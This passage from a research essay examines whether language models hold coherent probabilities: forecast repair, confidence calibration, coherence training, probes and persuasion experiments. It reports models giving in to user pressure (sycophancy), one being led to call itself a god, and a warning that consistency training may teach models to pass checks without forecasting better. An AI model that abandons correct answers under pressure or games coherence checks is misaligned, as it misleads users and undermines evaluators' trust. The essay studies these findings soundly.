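Each repair reduced violations of the rule it used. But repairing negations made the forecasts less accurate and more incoherent overall. For example, violations of the rules for "A and B" rose from 0.006 to 0.035. Repair with the law of total probability reduced the average violation of all ten rules, but the researchers found no reliable improvement in accuracy or on other rules across their experiments.

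A repair can create new incoherence because it adjusts each pair of answers separately. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to A and 0.5 to "A and B", which is coherent, but also gives 0.6 to the negation of A and 0.3 to the negation of "A and B". Repairing each claim with its own negation changes A to 0.5 and "A and B" to about 0.6. Each claim's probability and its negation's now sum to 1, but "A and B" has become more probable than A. To avoid this, the program would have to repair all four answers together.

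The loss of accuracy doesn't contradict the theorem either. The theorem's guarantee applies to the combined score for a question and its negation, whereas the Brier score in the table covers only the original questions. That score rose from 0.185 to 0.204 after one round of repair with negations. If the program had used plain averages, this rise would have required the answers to the negated questions, each subtracted from 1, to have a score of at least 0.223. GPT-4o mini was apparently worse at forecasting when the question was negated, and the repair mixed those worse answers into the better ones.

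### How a repair can gain more than it guarantees

By contrast, one round of repair with paraphrases lowered the Brier score by 0.009. The squared difference between the two answers averaged at most 0.013, because the violation in Paleka and colleagues' measure is never smaller than that squared difference. Replacing two answers with their plain average is guaranteed to lower their mean Brier score by a quarter of their squared difference, which is at most about 0.003 here. The actual fall was about three times as large. That may have been luck, or the paraphrases may have drawn better answers than the original questions did.

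An answer to a single question is always coherent by itself, so no replacement is guaranteed to improve it. Asking related questions can still help by averaging out errors. Suppose that $\theta$ is the best available probability for a claim, and that each of $k$ answers differs from it by an error with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. If the errors are independent, the expected Brier penalty of one answer is

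$$\theta(1-\theta)+\sigma^2$$

and that of the average of all $k$ is

$$\theta(1-\theta)+\frac{\sigma^2}{k}$$

With a typical error of 0.15, averaging two answers lowers the expected penalty by 0.011 and averaging ten lowers it by 0.020. Averaging may not lower the penalty on a particular question, since combining a good answer with a bad one gives a worse answer than the good one alone.

Errors that the answers share don't cancel. If each pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the last term becomes $\sigma^2\bigl(\rho+(1-\rho)/k\bigr)$, so with a correlation of 0.9 even an unlimited number of answers removes only a tenth of the variance. This matters for language models because all the answers come from one network. Shared errors are also why repeating each question helped so little in Andrews and Sarkar's tests.

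### Human forecasters

People who have learned different things make more independent errors, and repair has a better record with them. In *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008), Predd, Osherson and colleagues set out to combine forecasts from people who were incoherent or had left some questions unanswered. Later studies both project each person's answers and give more weight to people whose answers needed little correction. A common formula gives a person the weight

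$$e^{-\beta d}$$

where $d$ is the distance from her answers to their projection, and $\beta$ sets how heavily incoherence counts. For 0.9 and 0.3, $d$ is about 0.14, so with $\beta=10$ this pair gets about a quarter of the weight of a coherent one.

*Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (2011) found that weighting improved accuracy in a set of nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 US presidential election, collected from about 16,000 people. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, Karvetski and colleagues (2013) combined adjustment with weighting and improved on a simple average by up to 30%.

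These results don't show how much of the improvement came from projecting the answers and how much from giving some people's answers more weight than others'. Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, isolated the effect of weighting by projecting everyone's answers first and then comparing weighted with unweighted averages. In one set of data, 58 students had judged four statements on each of 60 topics. The statements on one topic were that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or the other was. Weighting lowered the average absolute error by up to 21.4%. None of this gain came from errors cancelling out, because each statement is either true or false, so the absolute error of an unweighted average equals the average absolute error of the individual answers.

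The gain was larger when all the other topics separated the related statements. Someone who knows that it was Armstrong gives coherent answers without trying, but someone who is guessing has to remember an answer from 60 questions earlier to stay coherent. When the related statements came one after another, guessers could also give coherent answers. Collins and colleagues therefore recommend spacing related questions apart when coherence is used as a sign of knowledge. For a language model, asking each question in a separate session provides this spacing, while asking them all in one prompt lets the model produce coherent numbers by arithmetic.

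Coherence on the other 59 topics was a much weaker guide to accuracy. It improved the results slightly when the questions were far apart and hardly at all when they were together. Students who were coherent about the moon landing tended to know about it, but were not generally better judges. Earlier studies by Wright and colleagues had found no consistent relation between coherence and accuracy, but Collins and colleagues think those studies were too small and used a measure of incoherence in which errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

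Even on the right topic, coherence can be a misleading sign of accuracy. Someone who is certain that Aldrin was the first person on the Moon is as coherent as someone who knows that it was Armstrong. The heaviest penalties for incoherence gave the lowest average error, but because they can favor people who are coherent and wrong, they also made more of the simulated groups do worse than an unweighted average.

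### Confidence in rival answers

Like the students who were guessing, a language model that doesn't know an answer may accept several incompatible ones. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, use this to correct overconfidence. In their example, a model that knows little about the actor Kang Ji-hwan gives a 60% probability that he was born in 1980 and, in a separate session, 60% that he was born in 1990. They suspect that a model with little information treats a claim's presence in the prompt as evidence that the claim is true, and they assume that this inflates its confidence in all rival answers by about the same factor.

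The correction divides by that factor. The model first generates rival answers and gives its confidence in each one separately. If $f(c_0)$ is its confidence in the main answer and $f(c_i)$ its confidence in a rival, the corrected value is

$$\frac{f(c_0)}{\max\bigl(1,\;f(c_0)+\sum_i w_i f(c_i)\bigr)}$$

For the two birth years this gives 0.6/1.2, or 50% each. The weights $w_i$ come from a small additional model that detects whether answers contradict or repeat one another, so that the same answer in different words doesn't count twice. Because of the maximum, the correction never raises a confidence.

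Dividing is not the same as projecting, and it lacks the guarantee. Applied to 0.9 and 0.3, it gives 0.75 and 0.25, and the penalty if A is true rises from 0.10 to 0.125. In practice it helped a great deal. Wang and Stengel-Eskin measured confidence by the token probability of "Yes" when they asked the model whether its answer was correct. These are the average Brier scores on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA for the small open-weight models and the harder SimpleQA for the larger ones:

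| Model | Original confidence | Divided by total | Averaged with answer frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.242 | 0.190 | 0.155 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.383 | 0.164 | 0.179 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.208 | 0.192 | 0.148 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.299 | 0.236 | 0.191 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.549 | 0.222 | 0.183 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.393 | 0.199 | 0.174 |

Four of the original scores are above 0.25, the score of someone who answers 50% every time. Any method that lowered the confidences behind those scores would have improved the scores. But dividing by the total also improved the ranking of the answers, which lowering every confidence by the same factor can't do. With GPT-4.1, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one rose from 0.64 to 0.73. It also rose for the other five models. The total therefore carries information about which answers are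 wrong. In a preliminary test with Qwen3-8B, the total confidence over ten candidate answers was higher on average when the model's own answer was wrong.

The gains are far larger than those from repairing stock forecasts because the incoherence is far larger. If a model gives 0.9 to each of ten rival answers, only one of which can be true, the arbitrage profit is 0.8 and the ceiling on the guaranteed gain is 0.64 per answer. Averaging the corrected confidence with the answer's frequency in repeated samples brings a further improvement for all but one model, as the last column of the table shows. The errors of the two readouts are partly different, which is rare for readouts from one network. The repair changes only the model's confidence and does not correct its wrong answers.

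### Training for coherence

Repairing incoherence after the model answers requires extra questions every time. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes making coherence part of training instead. A program would generate sets of related questions, collect the model's probabilities, and penalize the model by the arbitrage profit those probabilities allow. The program wouldn't need the answers, so it could use unlimited questions, including ones that a second model chose to expose incoherence. Andrews doesn't test the proposal and stresses that a coherent model could still have terrible opinions.

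The penalty doesn't distinguish accurate opinions from inaccurate ones, because every coherent set gets a penalty of zero. A model that assigned probability 1 every day to a stock rising by more than one standard deviation could answer all of Andrews and Sarkar's questions coherently, and it would usually be wrong. A small set of rules is even easier to satisfy. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster that answers 50% to everything satisfies the rules for negations, paraphrases and total probability. They warn that a model trained on consistency might learn to pass the checks without forecasting any better.

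The effect on accuracy also depends on how a model is made coherent. Projection never raises the total Brier score, but training on a penalty for incoherence has no such guarantee, and it changes weights that affect all of the model's answers. If a model gives a claim 0.9 and its negation 0.3, training could change these to 0.9 and 0.1, or to 0.5 and 0.5. Either pair would satisfy the penalty, but each scores worse than the original pair in one of the two possible worlds. Training for accuracy avoids this ambiguity and can also make a model more coherent. Andrews cites work by Chandak and colleagues (2025), who rewarded a model for accurate forecasts and found that its violations on Paleka and colleagues' tests fell, although consistency was not part of the reward.

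Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, did train models for a kind of coherence and measured the effect on accuracy. They had a model answer the same multiple-choice question again and again in one session, with its earlier answers in view. Its own answers give it no new evidence, so its probabilities shouldn't drift in a predictable direction. If $\theta_n$ stands for its probabilities after $n$ answers, then

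$$E[\theta_{n+k}\mid\text{the first } n \text{ answers}]=\theta_n$$

In one example with Llama-3.1-8B, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Training the model to give early probabilities that matched its average probabilities a few answers later reduced the drift, and this training used no correct answers. Adding five answers, sampled from the model beforehand, to the prompt also reduced the drift, and combining the two methods reduced it most.

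| Test | Accuracy: ordinary prompt | Accuracy: trained, with sampled answers | Brier: ordinary prompt | Brier: sampled answers only | Brier: trained, with sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyMMLU | 61.2% | 62.2% | 0.563 | 0.509 | 0.512 |
| AI2-ARC | 80.5% | 80.5% | 0.298 | 0.328 | 0.287 |
| CommonsenseQA | 78.0% | 77.0% | 0.345 | 0.432 | 0.330 |

The share of correct answers hardly changed. Training and sampled answers together improved the Brier scores on all three tests. These scores are higher than the earlier ones because they are evidently sums over all the options. Sampled answers alone did as well as the combination on TinyMMLU, but on the other two tests they gave worse scores than an ordinary prompt, even though they also reduced the drift. Kim and colleagues therefore describe freedom from drift as necessary but not sufficient for good probabilities, and note that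 their training stabilizes a model's opinions whether or not those opinions are correct.

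## Whether one stable state lies behind a model's answers

Training can make a model's answers more consistent, but that consistency doesn't show what the answers express. They might be noisy readings of one lasting credence. The model might instead have several credences in the same claim and use a different one in each context, or it might have no underlying credence, only outputs. These possibilities lead to different predictions about which answers will agree, so researchers can start testing them without first deciding what a belief is.

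### What each view predicts

Suppose a researcher asks about many claims in several contexts, and in every context asks several questions about each claim, such as a request for a number and an offer of a bet. After converting the answers to a common scale, she can write each one as

$$y_{ijk}=\mu_i+\delta_{ik}+\varepsilon_{ijk}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the part that all answers about claim $i$ share, $\delta_{ik}$ is a further part shared only by answers in context $k$, and $\varepsilon_{ijk}$ is whatever remains of the answer to question $j$. If the three parts vary independently, with variances $\sigma_\mu^2$, $\sigma_\delta^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, two different questions asked in the same context have a correlation across claims of

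$$\frac{\sigma_\mu^2+\sigma_\delta^2}{\sigma_\mu^2+\sigma_\delta^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

For two questions asked in different contexts, $\sigma_\delta^2$ drops out of the numerator.

If one state lies behind all the answers, $\sigma_\delta^2$ is close to zero and changing the context makes no difference. If context selects among several states, answers agree more within a context than between contexts. If there is no state, only the last part remains, and the answer to one question does not help predict the answer to another.

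Noise alone can't explain all the incoherence. In *Latent Coherence*, the gaps that remained after averaging over wordings were specific to particular items. Anyone who thinks a single state lies behind the answers therefore has to explain why the readout distorts some items more than others.

### Predicting decisions from probabilities

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder treat a belief as a hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, and test whether it predicts a model's responses to other prompts. They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three areas. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two versions of a survey experiment would produce the higher average response.

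Each case came with 16 prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, as a number, on a five-step scale or as a choice of range. The other 13 asked for a decision, and 12 of these set the stakes in one of three ways. For kidney disease, the prompt told the model to screen the patient if the probability was at least $t$, or offered a bet that won $r$ points if the patient was ill and lost one point otherwise, or made a missed case $r$ times as costly as an unnecessary test. Anyone who maximizes expected value should treat all three alike when

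$$t=\frac{1}{r+1}$$

For example, someone with a credence of 0.15 should take the bet that wins 9 points, because its threshold is 10%, and refuse the one that wins 4, because its threshold is 20%.

Smolin and Wilder assumed that the probability $p_j$ of saying yes to decision $j$ rises with $z$:

$$\ln\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}=\alpha_j+\beta_j\ln\frac{z}{1-z},\qquad \beta_j>0$$

Restrictions like this are essential because a single real number could otherwise encode any pattern of answers. They estimated $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ from some of the cases. For each new case, they inferred $z$ from the probability reports alone and predicted the decisions, then did the reverse.

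For highly capable models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order (guessing would get 50%). They remained accurate on whole subject areas and ways of setting the stakes that had been left out of the fitting. Adding a second hidden number barely improved them. In the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models were much less predictable, and the probability at which they accepted a bet was often higher than the probability at which they made the equivalent decision worded differently.

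These results count against the idea that a capable model's answers have nothing in common, but they don't show that its probabilities are coherent. Every prompt was about the same event, and none asked about its negation or a combination of events. If a model always gave a claim the probability $z$ and its negation $1.2-z$, one hidden number would predict both answers perfectly, even though they would always sum to 1.2 instead of 1.

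The common factor might also lie in the prompt. All 16 prompts about a patient contained the same details, such as age and blood pressure history, so a program that calculated a new risk score from them each time would pass the test. An interpretationist might call that score a belief. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

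A further experiment held the facts fixed. In each area, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reasoned about 30 cases five times each, and gave a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variance in a model's answers to a case depended on which reasoning came before. In the equation above, $\sigma_\delta^2$ was therefore about as large as $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. If all the answers about one patient had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the answers that followed the same piece of reasoning would still have a standard deviation of about 7 points.

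Probabilities also usually predicted decisions better when both followed the same reasoning, though probabilities that followed different reasoning still had some predictive power. This favours a mixture of the first two views, in which the model has a tendency common to all sessions and also forms an opinion within each one. But the model then read the reasoning as part of its text, so the opinion may be stored in the transcript as much as in the network.

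### Regular choices and unreliable explanations

A model can also behave regularly but describe that behavior badly. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had four small or mid-sized models choose between two drugs, two policies or two software products. Each model did this with and without extended reasoning. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes, which for drugs were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Neither option was better on all four, and the model had to name the attribute that mattered most to its choice.

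From 400 such problems per theme, Freedman and Toni estimated how much weight each model gave to each attribute. If $d_f$ is the number of levels by which option A beats option B on attribute $f$, and $p$ is the probability of choosing A, then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_f\beta_f d_f$$

The driver of a predicted choice is the attribute that contributes most to it. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.5 and safety a weight of 1. If drug A is one level better on efficacy and drug B is two levels better on safety, efficacy adds 1.5 in favour of A and safety adds 2 in favour of B, so the formula predicts B with safety as the driver.

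On new problems, the formula predicted 80.4% of choices, close to the limit set by the models' own variability. When the researchers repeated a problem, either with the options or attributes reordered or by sampling again, two choices agreed 73% of the time, so a rule that ignored the layout could be right at most about 84% of the time. However, the attribute the model named matched the driver in only 61.0% of cases.

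Close calls between two attributes explain only some of these mismatches. In the quarter of cases where the driver was clearest, models still named something else 11% of the time. In 314 cases of disagreement, Freedman and Toni removed one attribute from the prompt and asked again. Removing the driver changed the choice in 59% of cases, while removing the attribute the model had named changed it in 36%. The formula therefore identified what the choice depended on better than the model's own explanation did.

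This is consistent with the finding that stated probabilities predict decisions well. A person can know how confident she is without knowing what made her confident, and the models that reported their probabilities best were more capable than the ones tested here. Freedman and Toni use the term "superficial belief" for a stable pattern of outward behaviour, and claim only a weak version of it for these tasks. They measured priorities rather than credences. The pattern is evidence that the outputs aren't purely arbitrary, but every choice came from the same kind of short prompt, so we can't tell from it whether one state or several produced the choices.

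### How much coherence a probe supplies itself

Probes look for such a state inside the network. As Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point out, a probe never sees the sentences themselves, only the activations and, during training, the labels "true" and "false". A simple probe computes a weighted sum of the activations $h$ from one layer and turns it into a probability:

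$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until the probabilities fit the labels.

The constant $b$ alone can make coherent information look incoherent. Suppose the weighted sum is 1 for A and −1 for not-A, so that the network represents the two as opposites. With $b=0$, the probe gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, which sum to 1. With $b=0.5$, it gives 0.82 and 0.38, which sum to 1.20. The constant might be 0.5 because the training list contained more truths than falsehoods.

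A probe can also make the network look more coherent than it is. The researcher gives every negation the opposite label from the original sentence, so a probe that fits the labels assigns the two sentences probabilities that sum to about 1, even if the network never relates the sentences when it produces text.

Experiments that alter the activations are therefore stronger evidence than successful decoding. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested the four conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein set for belief. They trained probes on whole layers and on single attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier words. Large models separated truths from falsehoods well, probes trained on varied subjects worked across subjects, and shifting activations along a probe's direction reliably changed the models' behaviour, but coherence was only moderate.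 The effect on behaviour is evidence that the network uses something like the information the probe detects, which is hard to reconcile with the view that there is no state beyond the output.

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, by Samantha Dies, Branden Fitelson and Tina Eliassi-Rad, contains the stricter test in which at most about 0.2% of cases were coherent. Their probe sorted statements into true, false and neither, with invented places such as the city of Norminsk as training examples for "neither". A second probe did the same for sentences of the form "Given x, P". In the logic they adopted, such a sentence has the truth value of P unless x is false, in which case it is neither true nor false. Write $p$, $x$ and $c$ for the probabilities of P, of x and of the conditional sentence, with subscripts for true, false and neither. Coherence then requires

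$$c_T\le p_T,\qquad c_F\le p_F,\qquad x_F\le c_N\le p_N+x_F$$

These conditions leave almost no room for error. The three values of $c$ sum to 1, and their upper limits sum to $1+x_F$, so no value can fall more than $x_F$ below its limit. If x has a 0.01 probability of being false, two separately trained probes must give outputs within 0.01 of each other, and any difference must be in the permitted direction. Suppose P gets 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 for true, false and neither, and "Given x, P" gets 0.91, 0.05 and 0.04. These values fail because 0.91 is more than 0.90, although a typical adjustment of 0.003 per number would fix them.

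Dies and colleagues therefore also measured the distance to the nearest coherent set. The median adjustment per number was 0.015 for statements about cities, 0.052 for medical uses of drugs and 0.062 for definitions of words. These adjustments are much smaller than one would expect from the 0.2%, but many of the paired statements were unrelated, such as claims about two different cities. For those pairs, the test mainly checks whether an irrelevant opening clause changes the probe's output. A simpler type of probe also gave larger distances for the same networks. Dies and colleagues therefore describe their numbers as estimates based on the network's representations, not as direct observations of a unique credence.

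Artificial sequences provide other evidence that a network can track probabilities beyond those of its next word. A hidden Markov model produces symbols from a hidden state that changes at random. Two hidden states can make the same next symbol equally likely but differ in what they make likely later, so an ideal predictor has to track the probability of each hidden state. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tested ordinary language models on 40 such processes. Probes recovered these probabilities from the activations better than the next-symbol predictions alone would allow, and the advantage was largest where it should be in theory. This is good evidence against the view that a model has only outputs and no state behind them. However, the tracked states concern a sequence in the current context, while a credence about who directed *Fight Club* would have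 to last from one session to the next.

### Conversations that reverse a model's answers

If a single credence lies behind a model's answers, it should persist through a conversation that supplies no evidence against it. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to talk models out of five claims, including that the Earth is round and that 2 + 2 = 4. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026. In some of their 20 challenges they appealed to friendship, and in others they argued that a model which has only learned statistical patterns can't really know anything.

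Sokol and colleagues found a way to make every model give in, either by endorsing the falsehood or by withdrawing judgement. Some newer models resisted the appeals to friendship but gave in to arguments about whether they could know anything. A supplement to an earlier version of the work reported that Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 resisted in all five areas, so the conclusion about the newer models depends on how Sokol and colleagues applied the test.

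The criterion is also demanding, because a model failed it by giving in once in any of five runs. A model with an independent 2% chance of giving in at each turn would have an 87% chance of giving in at least once in 100 turns. Sokol and colleagues did not put people through the same conversations. They excluded answers that a model framed as hypothetical, but they note that a model might play along without saying so.

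Models also change their answers when nobody pushes them. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), 4% to 11% of answers changed after a plain "Are you sure?", compared with 15% to 34% when the user insisted on something false. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-3 was tested after the first stage of pre-training. Its average probability of dropping a verdict was 0.46 when the user merely mentioned having looked at the question again. A study of how pressure affects answers therefore needs a neutral remark for comparison.

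Dies and colleagues asked whether anything inside the network predicts which answers will move. They took the other statements x that the probe didn't class as false, and defined the stability of a belief P as the share of them for which "Given x, P" keeps enough support to count as believed. They then paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability and challenged each one three times. The less stable belief moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. But the typical difference was only 0.01 to 0.03, and the confidence interval excluded zero in the predicted direction in only 11 combinations. This is weak evidence that the models have connected internal states that affect their behaviour.

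Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that when a model gives in, its internal representation can change as well as what it says. They trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate correct from incorrect answers to general yes-or-no questions, including in a game where the model had to give the opposite of the right answer. They then replayed a conversation in which a chatbot talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The model's accuracy on general science questions fell only from 99% to 95%. On questions about chakras, it fell from 78% to zero, and the probe now scored the false answers as more factual than the true ones.

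The same reversal occurred in a conversation about machine consciousness. When a script had two chatbots argue about whether they were conscious, the representation switched back and forth with the speaker. Science-fiction stories had little effect. Such stories are open pretence, as is prompting a model to play Aristotle, which may explain why Sturgeon and colleagues found that the Aristotle prompt hardly changed the model's representation of truth. Lampinen and colleagues, who include Shanahan, interpret their results as role play rather than changes of belief. In the terms used above, $\mu$ dominates for general science and $\delta$ for whatever the conversation is about. These results are the best evidence so far for states selected by context, although they come from only a few conversations.

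The change was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and slight in the 4-billion one, so larger models were no steadier in this respect. Smolin and Wilder found that more capable models were more predictable, but they used neutral prompts and did not try to shift the model's point of view.

Training on text may produce this kind of dependence on context. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* shows in a simplified setting that a network can learn to separate true from false statements because true statements tend to appear together, so the distinction helps it predict what comes next. If a network learned the distinction for this reason, keeping track of what is presented as true in the current text could help its predictions.

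### An experiment to separate the views

Friedman and Duede argue that probes can't identify beliefs without evidence from behaviour in many settings. Their main example is the difference between believing a claim and accepting it, which means treating it as true for some practical purpose. A lawyer may accept in court that her client is innocent but still decline to lend him money. Like belief, acceptance guides behaviour and has to be fairly consistent, so a representation could meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions without being a belief. Belief differs from acceptance in that it responds to evidence and stays the same when only the practical stakes change. Fragmented belief raises the same difficulty, because a probe trained in one setting would find only one fragment. The objection is strongest against probes tested in a single setting. Lampinen and colleagues used a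 probe across many stages of a conversation and learned something they could not have learned from the answers alone.

An experiment that combined these methods could go further. It would use claims that a model must judge from what it learned in training, such as which of two rivers is longer, so that the prompt contains no facts for the answers to share. It would cover several types of context, including plain questions, long arguments and tasks with tools, with several sessions of each. At the end of each session, the researcher would ask for a probability, offer a bet and ask about the negation, each time continuing separately from the same text so that no answer could copy another. She would also subtract the average answer of other models, since widely known facts make any two competent models agree. She could then check how well one answer predicts another:

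| | Same session | Another session of the same type | A different type of context |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lasting state | Well | Well | Well |
| A state for each type of context | Well | Well | Poorly |
| A new state in each session | Well | Poorly | Poorly |
| No state beyond the output | Poorly | Poorly | Poorly |

Good prediction within a session could still come from the shared text, so the researcher would also need to intervene on the network. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.9 and not-A 0.3. She pushes the activations in the direction that a probe associates with falsity until the model's probability for A falls to 0.6, and she applies the same push to every question about A. (She would have to find the direction separately in each type of context, because Lampinen and colleagues found that the same push can have opposite effects at different points in a conversation.)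 If the probability of not-A rises to about 0.6 and the model starts refusing bets on A, both answers probably depend on one state, and a distorted readout explains why they sum to 1.2. If not-A stays at 0.3, the two answers come from different sources rather than a single credence.
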